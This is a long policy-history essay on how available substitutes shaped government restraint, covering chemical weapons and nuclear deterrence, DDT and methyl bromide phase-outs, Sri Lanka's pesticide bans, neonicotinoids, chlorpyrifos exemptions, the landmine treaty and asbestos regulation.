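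The United States kept chemical weapons partly because they were useful and partly because it already had them. It planned no further production until engineers had developed binary shells, which carry two less toxic chemicals that combine into a lethal agent after firing. Binary shells would be safer to store, but the government did not expect them before 1974. If the United States had owned no chemical weapons in 1969, the same officials probably would not have agreed to spend billions on acquiring them. They accepted the argument for retaliation in kind as a reason to keep a stockpile, but not as a reason to pay for one that worked as intended.

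The government gave up even less by promising not to use chemical weapons first. Kissinger remarked in October that such a promise should not trouble anyone, since the government could always change its mind.

### Giving up chemical retaliation

The United States made binary shells in the late 1980s, then stopped. In May 1991 President George H. W. Bush promised to give up chemical weapons, even for retaliation, once a worldwide ban took effect. He also dropped an earlier American demand to keep 2% of the stock until every country capable of making chemical weapons had joined. The United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and it came into force in 1997.

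Nuclear weapons alone cannot explain the timing, because the United States had had them since 1945. The army had wanted chemical weapons mainly for a war against the Warsaw Pact in Europe, and that alliance was breaking up in 1991. The army therefore had less need for what chemical weapons could do just as other ways of doing it improved, so it is difficult to say how much of the change was due to a substitute.

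The Gulf War of early 1991 suggested that an implied nuclear threat might replace retaliation in kind. Before the fighting, the Bush administration sent Iraqi leader Saddam Hussein a letter threatening the strongest possible response if he used chemical or biological weapons. *Don't Rule It In and Don't Rule It Out*, an American analyst's essay on nuclear deterrence, concludes that the letter seems to have made Iraq's leaders think a nuclear reply was likely. Iraq did not use its chemical weapons against the American-led coalition. American leaders later revealed in memoirs that they had already decided against a nuclear reply.

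The letter is weaker evidence for nuclear deterrence than it first appears. Its threats also covered the destruction of Kuwait's oil fields, which Iraqi forces set on fire anyway. They may have refrained from using gas for other reasons, including the coalition's protective equipment and fear of an invasion of Baghdad.

After the war, the United States kept its nuclear threat deliberately vague. In 1995 it repeated a promise not to use nuclear weapons against countries that had none, unless they were fighting alongside a nuclear-armed state. Officials also said that a chemical attack would bring a devastating response and could release the United States from its promise. William Cohen, the defence secretary, defended this ambiguity in 1998, arguing that it kept potential attackers unsure.

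The essay defends the same policy. It argues that ruling out a nuclear reply would leave the United States without a punishment to match a large germ attack, since conventional bombing might not do enough damage quickly enough. But explicitly promising nuclear retaliation, it argues, would suggest to other countries that they also needed nuclear weapons against germs and gas. It would also commit the United States to keeping its own indefinitely, because nobody could verify that every germ programme had ended. Vannoy's argument had raised an earlier version of this difficulty in 1969.

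The political scientist Scott Sagan opposed nuclear threats of this kind. One danger is that a president who has made such a threat will feel bound to carry it out. If that happened, the nuclear substitute would do far more harm than chemical retaliation, making the change a regrettable substitution.

Better defences could reduce this danger. The essay estimates that masks, suits, detectors and other equipment would cost $2,000–3,000 for each soldier and $200–300 for each civilian. A country with a million troops and 200 million people in cities would spend $2–3 billion on its forces and $40–60 billion on civilians. Defences reduce what an attacker can gain, so the defending country doesn't need such a terrible threat. They also help countries without nuclear weapons, although many couldn't afford to protect all their civilians.

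Chemical retaliation therefore had several partial substitutes. American conventional forces could punish an attacker, protective equipment could reduce the damage, and inspectors under the new treaty could look for stocks. The nuclear threat remained for the worst cases. These substitutes were better against a country like Iraq, which could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, than they would have been against the Soviet Union.

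### The poor man's atomic bomb

The American case suggests that countries generally lose interest in chemical and biological weapons once they have nuclear ones. This would follow from the common view that chemical and biological weapons are a "poor man's atomic bomb", which countries want when they can't obtain nuclear weapons.

Horowitz and Narang's *Poor Man's Atomic Bomb?* (2014) tested whether nuclear, biological and chemical weapons substitute for one another, using data on which countries had sought or held each type over time. It found that the three were generally complements while countries were pursuing them, so a country that sought one was more likely to seek the others. A state that feels threatened may try several programmes at once. Once countries acquired nuclear weapons, they became less interested in the other types, and some were willing to give them up.

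These findings are compatible. A government that doesn't know which programmes will succeed can start all three, then drop the less useful ones once it has a nuclear weapon. The United States pursued all three in the 1940s and later dropped two, but the long delay is puzzling. It gave up biological weapons 24 years after its first nuclear weapon, and promised to give up chemical weapons only after 46 years.

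*The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb* (Poor Toulabi, 2021), a Dutch doctoral dissertation, challenged both the thesis and the data behind it. Outsiders often find it hard to tell whether a country has a secret weapons programme, so researchers who rely on governments' suspicions can count programmes that never existed. Western governments, for example, long suspected Libya of having a biological weapons programme, but after Libya agreed to disarm in 2003, British and American experts found that it had none. Iraq had ended its programmes about ten years before the 2003 invasion meant to remove them.

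Errors of this kind can make nuclear weapons look like a better substitute for germ weapons than they are, because outsiders may be quicker to suspect countries without nuclear weapons. Suppose that 20 of 100 non-nuclear states and 2 of 10 nuclear states really have a germ programme, a rate of 20% in both groups. If a researcher wrongly counts 20 more non-nuclear states, the non-nuclear rate appears to be 40%. Nuclear weapons then seem to halve the chance of having a germ programme, although they have no effect.

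For the chapter *Do States Treat Chemical and Biological Weapons as a 'Poor Man's Atomic Bomb'?*, Poor Toulabi built a new dataset of chemical and biological programmes since the Second World War and reran the test. He found that having nuclear weapons had no significant effect. Most nuclear states already had chemical or biological weapons when they acquired nuclear ones, and kept them for years afterwards.

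A statistically insignificant result doesn't prove that there is no effect, especially with so few cases. Only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons. Suppose seven of them already had a biological weapons programme when they did so. Only the other three could then provide evidence on whether nuclear weapons prevent a country from starting such a programme. If one of the three started a programme, the rate would be 33%, and if two did, it would be 67%, so a mistake about one country could change the conclusion. The seven could provide evidence on whether nuclear weapons lead countries to abandon existing programmes, but any that abandoned theirs did so in different circumstances.

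An ally's nuclear weapons might also replace a country's own germ weapons. If so, countries with a nuclear-armed ally should be less likely to pursue germ weapons than countries without one.

But such a pattern would not show that the ally's protection was the cause, because allies with nuclear weapons may also prevent weapons programmes by imposing conditions. West Germany, for example, promised in 1954 not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory, as part of the agreement that brought it into NATO. Few countries have pursued biological weapons, so classifying a few of them differently could also change any comparison.

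American documents show that particular officials valued biological weapons less because the United States had nuclear weapons. They do not establish that nuclear weapons usually have this effect. The statistical data are disputed and have not settled the question so far, so the American case may be less typical than it looked.

### Countries without a nuclear deterrent

Egypt is an example of how lacking a nuclear deterrent might make restraint harder. It used chemical weapons in Yemen between 1962 and 1967, and it has never signed the Chemical Weapons Convention. It has linked its refusal to Israel's position outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Israel is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, and Egypt argues that it should not have to give up one class of weapon while its neighbour keeps a more powerful one.

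The link may also be a bargaining position. By staying outside the treaty, Egypt keeps pressure on Israel over its nuclear weapons, whether or not Egypt still has chemical weapons or would want to use them. Its refusal to join therefore doesn't prove that it regards chemical weapons as a military substitute for nuclear ones.

Some nuclear-armed countries have also stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention. North Korea, which has tested nuclear weapons, has not signed it, and Israel has signed but not ratified it. Whatever security their nuclear weapons may have given them, it was not enough to make either government accept the treaty.

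The Chemical Weapons Convention reached almost universal membership within ten years of taking effect. Most of its members have no nuclear weapons, and many are not protected by a nuclear-armed ally. This refutes the claim that countries need a nuclear deterrent before they will accept a ban on chemical weapons, but the evidence is weaker than the number of members suggests, because most had never had chemical weapons and gave up little by joining.

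Libya gave up its chemical and nuclear programmes together in 2003, in exchange for an end to sanctions and normal relations with Western countries. It replaced its chemical weapons with trade and better relations with the countries it had armed itself against, rather than with a nuclear deterrent.

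## Were alternatives in place before pesticides were banned?

For most banned pesticides, farmers could already buy another chemical that killed the same pests, because governments usually ban only one or a few pesticides at a time. Problems arose when the banned product was the only one that worked well on a particular crop, or when a government banned all pesticides at once. Pesticide cases are also better documented than most, because officials often had to record what they counted as alternatives.

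### DDT on cotton

American farmers began spraying DDT, a cheap insecticide, in 1945. It stays in soil for years, collects in animal fat and thins the eggshells of some birds. In *Consolidated DDT Hearings*, William Ruckelshaus (1972), the EPA's first administrator, explained why he was ending nearly all of DDT's remaining farm uses.

About 86% of the DDT that Americans still used went on cotton, so the decision depended mainly on whether cotton growers had an alternative. They had methyl parathion, an organophosphate (a family of insecticides that attack the nervous system), and most of them already used it. In most areas that relied on DDT, growers sprayed a mixture of four pounds of toxaphene (another insecticide), two of DDT and one of methyl parathion. Some occasionally sprayed methyl parathion alone at a higher concentration, so it was already a proven substitute against the same insects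 on the same fields.

Methyl parathion also seems to have been affordable. Witnesses testified that it cost less per application than the mixture with DDT. Others said that growers would have to spray more often, and one study of a limited area put the increase in variable costs at 5% an acre. Ruckelshaus gave the extra cost little weight, partly because cotton growers received a federal subsidy, and he pointed out that growers in Arkansas and Texas had kept planting cotton as their use of DDT fell. The Department of Agriculture objected that insects were becoming resistant to organophosphates such as methyl parathion, but they were becoming resistant to DDT too.

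Ruckelshaus's reasoning on DDT is unusually direct evidence that a substitute influenced a decision. He wrote that the risks to human health might be acceptable if the country were forced to use DDT, but not if it could avoid them. He did not think the law required a substitute, since a high enough risk could by itself justify cancelling a pesticide. But he thought DDT's possible cancer risk was "remote and unquantifiable", so his argument relied heavily on the alternatives.

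### Who decided that cotton growers could manage?

Officials disagreed about the same evidence. In April 1972 the hearing examiner recommended keeping every use that the Department of Agriculture called essential. Ruckelshaus overruled him, noting that the parties had agreed only that the department *considered* those uses essential, not that the crops had no alternative. An appeals court upheld his order, although it thought the facts might also have supported the opposite decision, according to the summary in Environmental Law Reporter's *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA*.

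Three small uses of DDT had no adequate registered substitute: onions, stored sweet potatoes, and green peppers where corn borers were numerous. Pepper growers on the Delmarva Peninsula, on the Atlantic coast, used about 13,500 pounds of DDT a year. Three other chemicals could control the corn borer, but only while infestation stayed below 30%. EPA staff and the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, wanted to cancel these uses anyway because farmers could plant something else. Ruckelshaus answered that nobody had shown how long that would take. He let the growers ask for more time, but they had to show that a shortage was likely or that they needed a transition period. The last farm uses ended in April 1973, when the EPA also refused a new registration for stored sweet potatoes (Environmental Law Reporter, *Cancellation of Last Agricultural Registrations for DDT Use*).

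Non-chemical methods played a small part in Ruckelshaus's decision. Witnesses described pest-management programmes for cotton, including one that attacked boll weevils before they settled in for the winter, and he accepted these as promising in the long run. But he based the decision on chemicals that farmers could buy the following season. He relied on non-chemical means only for minor uses, such as keeping bats out of military buildings.

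### A replacement that poisoned its users

Methyl parathion breaks down faster than DDT and does not build up in the food chain, but it is far more poisonous to anyone who breathes it or gets it on their skin. The hearing examiner had warned, in a report in the EPA's archive, that removing DDT suddenly would probably push farmers towards highly toxic replacements. Ruckelshaus agreed about the danger. Four people had died when tobacco growers first started using methyl parathion, and witnesses blamed organophosphates for almost half of reported pesticide poisonings.

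He therefore delayed the ban until 31 December 1972, which gave officials time to train farm workers and introduce growers to less toxic products such as carbaryl. He argued for going ahead because a careful user could apply methyl parathion safely, whereas no amount of care could keep DDT where the farmer put it. In his view, growers should not escape the consequences of their own negligence by exposing everyone else to a long-term hazard.

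That principle is reasonable when the person who chooses the chemical also handles it, but on a large farm the owner chooses and hired workers spray. The switch reduced a shared harm but increased the danger to a smaller group, many of whom had no say in the choice. It was a regrettable substitution, and an unusual one because the official who ordered it described the problem in advance. The change may still have been an improvement overall, depending on how one weighs the poisoning of workers against harm to wildlife and a suspected cancer risk.

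Ruckelshaus also conceded that substitutes might turn out to persist or build up in the food chain in ways that nobody yet knew.

### DDT against malaria

The 1972 order left public health officials free to use DDT and the manufacturer free to export it. Ruckelshaus said that the United States would not presume to judge what other countries needed. The Stockholm Convention of 2001, a treaty on chemicals that persist in the environment, also made an exception for public health. Its parties may use DDT only against insects that carry disease, following World Health Organization guidance, and only where they have no safe, effective and affordable local alternative. At least every three years, they review whether any of them still needs DDT for this purpose.

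DDT's persistence was its main fault in cotton fields, but on the inside walls of houses it means that one treatment can kill mosquitoes for six months or more. Organophosphates break down sooner, so health workers have to spray more often, which poor countries may not be able to afford.

South Africa's experience shows that a good substitute can stop working. In 1996 its malaria programme replaced DDT with pyrethroids, a newer family of insecticides. A mosquito species resistant to pyrethroids then returned, and reported cases rose from fewer than 10,000 in 1995 to more than 60,000 in 2000. The government went back to DDT that year and cases fell sharply, though new drugs introduced soon afterwards account for part of the fall. Officials who judged pyrethroids adequate in 1996 were probably right at the time.

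The convention leaves this judgement mostly to the government that wants to use DDT. Its word "locally" also means that treated bed nets or another spray are not an alternative for a district that can't afford them or whose mosquitoes have become resistant to the insecticide, even if these products are sold elsewhere.

### Methyl bromide after the deadline

Methyl bromide is an ozone-depleting gas that growers put into the soil before planting, mainly for strawberries and tomatoes, to kill fungi, worms and weeds. In 1997 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed that industrial countries would cut their use by 25% in 1999, 50% in 2001 and 70% in 2003, and stop by 2005. Developing countries would stop by 2015. The parties exempted fumigation for quarantine and before shipping, and allowed further exemptions for "critical" uses.

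Exemptions kept large amounts of methyl bromide in use after 2005. The figures below, in tonnes, come from UNEP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024), except for the final exemption, which the parties granted later that year.

| Year of use | Governments asked for | Parties allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2005 | 18,700 | 16,050 |
| 2007 | 10,670 | 9,161 |
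| 2010 | 4,044 | 3,572 |
| 2014 | 484 | 484 |
| 2015 | 917 | 745 |
| 2020 | 111 | 83 |
| 2025 | 2.85 | 2.85 |

The rise in 2015 came when developing countries reached their own deadline and could apply for exemptions. The last user was a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island in Canada, which had needed about 5 tonnes a year for over a decade. UNEP's *Decision XXXVI/8* records Canada's commitment not to ask for any exemptions in 2026. Industrial countries therefore took twenty years longer than planned to phase out the "critical" uses.

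The totals probably make the transition look more complete than it is. UNEP's expert committee on methyl bromide thinks countries may hold around 1,000 tonnes of old stock that they don't have to report. Some growers may be using it instead of an alternative.

### The test for a critical use

The committee had found alternatives well before the deadline. In 1994 it reported that less than 10% of use lacked a viable alternative. In 1998 it reported alternatives for 95% of uses and found that no single crop needed the chemical. *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* (Gareau 2010) recounts that by 2003 the committee considered alternatives technically and economically viable for all uses on strawberries and tomatoes. The parties nevertheless allowed almost 10,000 tonnes for American strawberries and tomatoes in 2005.

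The exemption rules made this possible because they were looser than the essential-use test for CFCs, which depended on the needs of society as a whole. A use of methyl bromide counted as critical if losing the chemical would cause "a significant market disruption", in the wording of EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*, and the user had no feasible alternative suited to the particular crop and circumstances. The government asking for the exemption decided whether both conditions applied. The committee could recommend less, but the parties made the final decision, and in 2003 the American delegation warned them that a refusal could break up the domestic political coalition that supported the treaty.

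The American case relied on research partly funded by the California Strawberry Commission, in which economists at the University of California, Davis, predicted that some growers would lose money and foreign competitors would gain market share. Other economists, with support from the committee, found that giving up methyl bromide was worthwhile for society as a whole. Both findings can be true, because a change can benefit a country even if some of its strawberry growers lose money. The rules gave more weight to the growers' losses.

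Economists also disagreed about the size of those losses. One study that Gareau cites found that growers would eventually bear only a fraction of the initial cost, presumably because the price of strawberries would rise. Growers can raise prices more easily on fresh strawberries, which spoil too fast to travel far. Frozen strawberries are traded worldwide, so a grower who raises the price loses customers.

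### Why strawberry growers could resist

CFC producers such as DuPont could hope to sell the replacement. Methyl bromide producers had no replacement to sell, so a ban would only cost them business. They also sat on the expert committee from the start. Gareau reports that on this committee, the leaders of the process met the obstruction they had once expected from CFC producers but never encountered.

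Growers who gave up methyl bromide had to compete with growers who might still use it, since the treaty gave developing countries ten more years. An earlier version of American law would have ended its use in 2001, four years before Europe, but Congress changed the date to match the treaty's. The growers feared losing ground to competitors (the "rivalry gain" in the earlier illustration) as well as the cost of the substitute.

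Gareau thinks that this fear was mostly misplaced. By 2003 China grew more strawberries than any other country and used very little methyl bromide, and he attributes California's difficulties more to the cost of land and labour. But China's yield per acre was only a third of California's, and its low use of methyl bromide may be one of several reasons. China's example therefore shows that a country can compete with very little methyl bromide, but not that a Californian grower would lose nothing by giving it up.

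Strawberries also received little public attention. Campaigners had persuaded American shoppers to avoid spray cans in the 1970s, but a shopper can't tell how a grower treated the soil. Refrigeration and electronics mattered far more to the economy, yet their users gave up CFCs sooner than strawberry growers gave up methyl bromide. A technology's importance to society is evidently a poor guide to how hard it will be to remove.

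In this case UNEP's committee counted both chemical and non-chemical methods as alternatives, and the parties noted that combining them gives excellent results. One non-chemical method starves soil organisms of oxygen by mixing plant material into wet soil and covering it with plastic. Unlike a new fumigant, a method like this has no single manufacturer to promote it. Some of the new fumigants were hardly an improvement for people nearby. Methyl iodide, for example, is toxic and a suspected cause of cancer, and its maker withdrew it from the American market in 2012 after a long fight in California.

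### Sri Lanka's cheap bans

Sri Lanka, by contrast, banned pesticides because many people were dying by swallowing them in the 1980s and 1990s, often when help was nearby but could not save them. The government banned parathion and methyl parathion in 1984, the other most toxic products, including monocrotophos and methamidophos, in 1995, and endosulfan in 1998. Ruckelshaus had named monocrotophos among the substitutes for DDT on cotton, so by 1995 Sri Lanka was banning DDT's replacements because of the harm he had predicted.

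The bans saved many lives. In a 2007 study, David Gunnell and colleagues counted 19,769 fewer suicides in the country in 1996–2005 than in the ten years before. Other things changed too, but the fall was mainly in poisoning, and many people who swallow a less toxic product survive.

Sri Lanka's pesticide bans do not seem to have caused farmers measurable losses. In 2008 Gamini Manuweera and colleagues compared the country's yields of rice and other crops before and after the bans with those of nearby countries, and found no drop in the years after 1995 or 1998. The cost of insecticide for growing rice varied widely by year and place, but the changes did not coincide with the bans. After South Korea banned the weedkiller paraquat in 2011–12, South Korean researchers reported fewer suicides and no visible effect on harvests.

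National averages can hide losses on particular farms. Manuweera also ran the office that regulated pesticides in Sri Lanka, so he was partly assessing his own work. The finding is still plausible, because farmers could buy less toxic organophosphates and carbamates that killed the same insects. When choosing what to ban, the regulator knew what would stay on sale, so it could easily avoid leaving a crop unprotected.

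The order of the bans caused one regrettable substitution. After the government banned the most toxic organophosphates in 1995, some farmers switched to endosulfan. In the hospital records that Darren Roberts and colleagues (2003) studied, endosulfan deaths rose from one in 1994 to 50 in 1998. The government then banned endosulfan too, and by 2001 the number had fallen to three.

### Sri Lanka's expensive ban

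As a presidential candidate in 2019, Gotabaya Rajapaksa promised to move Sri Lanka to organic farming over ten years. In the spring of 2021 his government abruptly banned imports of synthetic fertilisers and pesticides. He gave health reasons, but the country was also running out of foreign currency, and fertiliser was an expensive import.

Sri Lanka had an organic alternative that was proven on some farms, but not nearly enough of it. Urea, the usual nitrogen fertiliser, is 46% nitrogen. If compost contains 1.5%, a farmer needs about 30 tonnes of it to replace one tonne of urea, and someone has to make, move and spread it. The government ordered organic fertiliser from China, then refused the shipment after Sri Lankan scientists reported harmful bacteria in samples.

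Within weeks of the ban, agricultural economists in Sri Lanka warned that average rice yields could fall by about 25% and tea yields by 35%. The government eased the ban in October and lifted it in late November, after seven months. According to official statistics, the main rice harvest in early 2022 was about 1.9 million tonnes, down from 3.1 million a year earlier. The area harvested was nearly the same, so yields per hectare fell by more than a third. Tea output fell by about 16% in 2022.

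The ban explains only part of that. World fertiliser prices had risen sharply, and by early 2022 Sri Lanka could hardly pay for imports, so many farmers would have gone short even without the ban. The harvests also don't show how much damage came from losing pesticides and how much from losing fertiliser, though fertiliser probably mattered more.

The comparison with the 1990s is useful because the country, the main crop and many of the farmers were the same. In 1995 and 1998 a regulator removed specific pesticides and left others that did the same job. In 2021 a president removed all chemical pesticides, and counted a non-chemical method as adequate without asking whether farmers could get enough of it. The government reversed the ban, so this is a case of restraint that failed for lack of a substitute. It is not evidence against non-chemical methods in general, because a ten-year transition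 might have gone differently.

### Sugar beet in France

Neonicotinoids are insecticides related to nicotine. Seed companies coat seeds with them, and the chemical spreads through the growing plant. This protects the plant for weeks but can also harm bees. A 2016 French law banned neonicotinoids from September 2018, earlier and more broadly than the European Union did.

ANSES, the French agency that assesses health and environmental risks, reviewed the alternatives in 2018. It examined 130 uses and found only six with no alternative. For 78% of uses it found at least one non-chemical method, although for most uses the main alternative was another insecticide. The government could reasonably treat these findings as grounds for going ahead with the ban.

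Sugar beet showed the limits of counting uses this way. Aphids infect beet with viruses that turn the leaves yellow and shrink the root. In 2020, after a mild winter, aphids arrived early and in large numbers, and the national yield fell by about 30%. Growers plan for bad years like this, when an alternative that usually works can fail. In December 2020 parliament allowed treated beet seed again until 2023. The exception ended slightly early because the European Court of Justice ruled in January 2023 that member states could not grant emergency permits for seeds treated with products that the EU had expressly banned.

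Acetamiprid, another neonicotinoid, remained legal in the rest of the EU. Beet and hazelnut growers complained that competitors elsewhere in the EU could use it. In July 2025 parliament passed a law, informally named after the senator Laurent Duplomb, that would have allowed exceptions to the French ban where alternatives were missing or plainly inadequate. More than two million people signed a petition against it. On 7 August the Constitutional Council struck out the exception because parliament had not limited it to particular crops, set a proper time limit or restricted how farmers could apply the chemical. The same court had upheld the 2020 exception, partly because it covered one crop for a few years.

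The French growers had the same grievance as the Californians but less success. This may be partly because their opponents could point to bees, which the public cares about and can picture. Another reason is that a French court reviewed the exception, whereas the Montreal Protocol left the decision to governments bargaining with one another.

### Chlorpyrifos, an organophosphate with 22 exemptions

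In May 2025 the parties to the Stockholm Convention agreed to eliminate chlorpyrifos, an organophosphate that damages the human nervous system. Ruckelshaus had accepted organophosphates in 1972 partly because they appeared not to persist or travel far. The convention covers only chemicals that persist and travel far, so his doubt about substitutes was justified for at least this organophosphate. But he did not discuss chlorpyrifos by name, and it is far less persistent than DDT.

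The exemptions cover a great deal of farming. The United Nations' *Amendments to Annex A* (2025) allows continued use against named pests on 18 crops, including rice, wheat, maize, soya beans and cotton. Four more exemptions cover leaf-cutting ants, locusts, ticks on cattle, and borers and termites in the foundations of buildings. The exemptions last five years, and parties must notify the treaty's secretariat to use one, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 2 May 2025*. The ban takes effect on 16 December 2026 for parties that have not opted out.

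The convention's expert committee had recommended only seven exemptions. The parties raised the number to 22 without asking the committee to review the additions, according to the Pesticide Action & Agroecology Network's *PAN International at Stockholm* (2025). The network campaigns against pesticides, but its figure of 22 matches the treaty text. India's pesticide manufacturers had opposed the listing with their government's support, and AgriBusiness Global's *India: Chlorpyrifos Receives Specific Exemption for Production and Use* presents the five-year exemption as a significant result for them.

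In each of these treaties, experts found alternatives for most uses, and governments kept more uses than the experts advised. Countries that wanted methyl bromide had to justify a number of tonnes each time, and the amounts shrank almost every year. Chlorpyrifos has no annual limit on quantity, so a country that registers an exemption for its use on rice can let farmers spray as much as they want until the exemption expires. Those farmers have less reason to look for a replacement before the last year or two, when they can argue for an extension because none is ready.

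## Has restraint come without a substitute, or failed to come despite one?

Both have happened. In 2013 the European Union banned the sale of cosmetics tested on animals, although scientists had no replacement for several of the tests. Drivers burned leaded petrol for about a century, although chemists knew from the start of other ways to prevent engine knock. Cases are harder to judge when a government says it will give something up once it has a substitute, because the government then decides what counts as one.

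### The American landmine promise

An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or trips its wire. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans these mines but allows antitank mines and charges that a soldier sets off by hand. The United States did not sign. President Clinton said it needed the mines to defend South Korea. He also wanted to keep "mixed" systems, which scatter antipersonnel and antitank mines together so that enemy soldiers on foot can't easily clear a path for their tanks.

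On 15 May 1998 Samuel Berger, Clinton's national security adviser, wrote to Senator Patrick Leahy that the United States would sign by 2006 if it succeeded "in identifying and fielding suitable alternatives" to both kinds of weapon. According to Human Rights Watch's *U.S. Antipersonnel Landmine Policy*, the Pentagon treated 2006 as an "objective" and said that the search for alternatives to mixed systems had "no deadline". So the Pentagon, which wanted to keep the mines, was in charge of finding out whether it could do without them. Clinton put the budget for the search at $970 million, according to *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*.

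A National Research Council committee then reviewed the progress of the search in *Alternative Technologies to Replace Antipersonnel Landmines* (2001). It compared candidates with mines already in service, using the hand-laid M14 and M16 as the standard against soldiers on foot and Volcano, a mixed system, as the standard against vehicles. The committee scored each candidate on military effectiveness, humanitarian effects, technical risk, cost and the changes in tactics it would require. It had no time to run simulations and admitted that the scores were subjective.

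The committee found a replacement for the hand-laid mines, a system called NSD-A in which a soldier identifies the intruder and decides whether to fire. It thought NSD-A could be ready by 2006, work at least as well as the old mines, and kill fewer friendly troops and civilians. The Pentagon was also considering a software switch that would let the system fire without a soldier. With the switch on, NSD-A would be a victim-activated mine and would break the treaty. The committee concluded that NSD-A had significant advantages over the old mines even without the switch.

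The National Research Council expected no full equivalent to mixed systems by 2006. A weapon called Hornet could do most of the job but, unlike Volcano, could not be delivered from a distance. The committee thought better antitank mines might later remove the need for mixed systems.

The Ottawa Convention allows no reservations, so a country can't join, give up its hand-laid mines and keep its mixed systems. Whether a country joined therefore depended on the function that was hardest to replace. The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem with essential-use exemptions, which let the CFC phase-out proceed without waiting for CFC-free asthma inhalers.

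The committee said that nobody would have commissioned its study without the convention, which makes this a case of induced innovation in a country that had not signed the convention. It also warned that some alternatives that complied with the convention might be less humane than the newer American mines, which destroy themselves after a set time.

In 2004 the Bush administration dropped the goal of joining the Mine Ban Treaty. The army later fielded Spider, a version of the mine alternative NSD-A that a soldier fires by remote control, so the United States had a substitute for hand-laid mines and still did not join. Time reported in 2014 that the Obama administration said it was "diligently pursuing solutions" that would let it join. President Trump cancelled Obama's limits on mines in 2020, and President Biden restored similar ones in 2022.

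On 2 December 2025 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, lifted the limits again. In his memo (Department of War, 2025), he argues that mines delay an enemy while using fewer soldiers and munitions. He removed geographic limits but still allows only mines that self-destruct within 30 days. In the same memo, written 27 years after Berger's letter, he also asks the armed services to explore alternatives to landmines.

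The United States was more restrained in practice than in policy. Abramson (2026) notes in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that it had produced no new mines and had used banned ones only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. It had also given up its long-lasting mines, apart from those kept for Korea and for training. Giving up long-lasting mines was a smaller step than giving up all mines, and it fits the claim that substitutes help, since self-destructing mines did the same job.

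By September 2000 every NATO member except the United States and Turkey had signed the convention. According to a footnote in the National Research Council study, the United States and a few western European countries held most of the self-destructing mines. Those European countries agreed to give theirs up before any full equivalent existed. Their choice was easier because they faced less danger than South Korea did and could expect American help in a war, but it shows that a full equivalent was not necessary.

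### Finland bought substitutes and left anyway

Finland joined the convention later than most of Europe and used the time to prepare. According to the government's answer to a written question, in the Finnish Parliament's *Vastaus kirjalliseen kysymykseen KK 102/2019 vp* (2019), the armed forces began studying replacements in 2004, tested systems in 2007–08 and started buying them in 2009, three years before Finland joined. The programme received €200 million in extra funding, and the armed forces spent another €104 million on heavy rocket launchers. According to PIA (2025), Finland's defence industry association, the purchases included modern antitank mines, directional fragmentation charges, night-vision equipment and drones.

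Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the convention in December 2025, the first countries to do so. Finland followed on 10 January 2026 and Poland in February.

The official reasons have little to do with failed substitutes. In the *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian and Polish Ministers of Defence*, published by the Polish Ministry of National Defence in March 2025, the ministers cite the growing threat from Russia and Belarus. They want "flexibility and freedom of choice" and to show that their countries will use every necessary measure to defend themselves. In *Statement by President of the Republic of Finland Alexander Stubb*, Stubb said that Finland faced no immediate military threat but had a long border with Russia, which is not bound by the treaty.

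SaferGlobe (2025), a Finnish think tank, argued that the replacements had filled the gap so well that many people thought the army was stronger after joining than before. SaferGlobe opposed leaving, but a document in the records of the Finnish Parliament (2022) partly supports its account. One purpose of the old mines was to make it harder for enemy soldiers to clear antitank mines by hand, and the document lists special charges, bought to go with the antitank mines, that prevent clearance. It also says that the new capabilities had mattered considerably to the defence system.

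The government seems to have changed its mind about what kind of war to prepare for. The Finnish Parliament's *Punkt i protokollet PR 59/2025 rd* (2025) gives the reason as being able to fight a long, large-scale war if necessary. According to The Barents Observer, the armed forces also said that mines were simple to use, which suits an army of conscripts. PIA called the traditional mine cost-effective and relatively easy to make. A directional charge with a trained operator may be a better weapon than a mine, but a country may not be able to afford enough of them for a border of more than 1,300 kilometres.

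Russia was also outside the treaty in 2012, so the rivalry gain was not new, but Finland had come to think it more likely to matter. Suppose that having mines would be worth 10 units to Finland in a war, and that by leaving the treaty it loses 1 unit in reputation and alliances whether or not war comes. Leaving is then worthwhile once the chance of war exceeds 10%. If substitutes cut the value of having mines to 4 units, leaving is worthwhile only once the chance exceeds 25%. On this reasoning, good substitutes allow restraint to survive a higher risk of war, but a high enough risk can still end it.

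Ukraine tried to suspend the treaty in July 2025 while at war, which the treaty does not permit, and has since made and used its own mines. The five departures are serious but represent a small share of the membership. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) counts 162 countries still bound, including three that joined during the latest reporting period. Poland is moving to buy almost 15 million mines from its own manufacturers, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026).

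### Asbestos in court

Asbestos is a group of fibrous minerals that resist heat and wear. The fibres cause lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, often decades after someone inhales them. On 12 July 1989 the EPA issued a rule that would have phased out about 94% of American asbestos consumption over seven years.

Manufacturers sued, and on 18 October 1991 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down most of the rule in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The Toxic Substances Control Act then required the EPA to choose the "least burdensome" measure that gave adequate protection. The judges said that the agency had gone almost straight to a ban without properly assessing milder options such as warning labels or limits on exposure.

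They also objected that the EPA had counted the lives that removing asbestos would save without estimating how many deaths the replacements might cause. Ductile iron and plastic were the main substitutes for asbestos-cement pipe, and making either could expose workers to carcinogens. The EPA conceded that the cancer risk from making iron pipe might be comparable. For brakes, a study the agency had commissioned warned that many substitutes were not ready, and that extra deaths from skidding might outweigh the lives saved. The court thought the EPA's case on brakes was its strongest, apart from this problem.

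The EPA knew that some products had no substitute but planned to ban them anyway, expecting the ban to produce replacements and intending to grant waivers where none appeared. The judges agreed that a ban can lead to innovation, but they said the agency needed a stronger case where nothing could yet replace the product. In effect, the EPA had to show the benefits of innovation before issuing the rule that would cause it. The judges also said that waivers did not solve the problem, because each firm would have to prove it deserved one. The Montreal Protocol's essential-use exemptions put the same burden on users.

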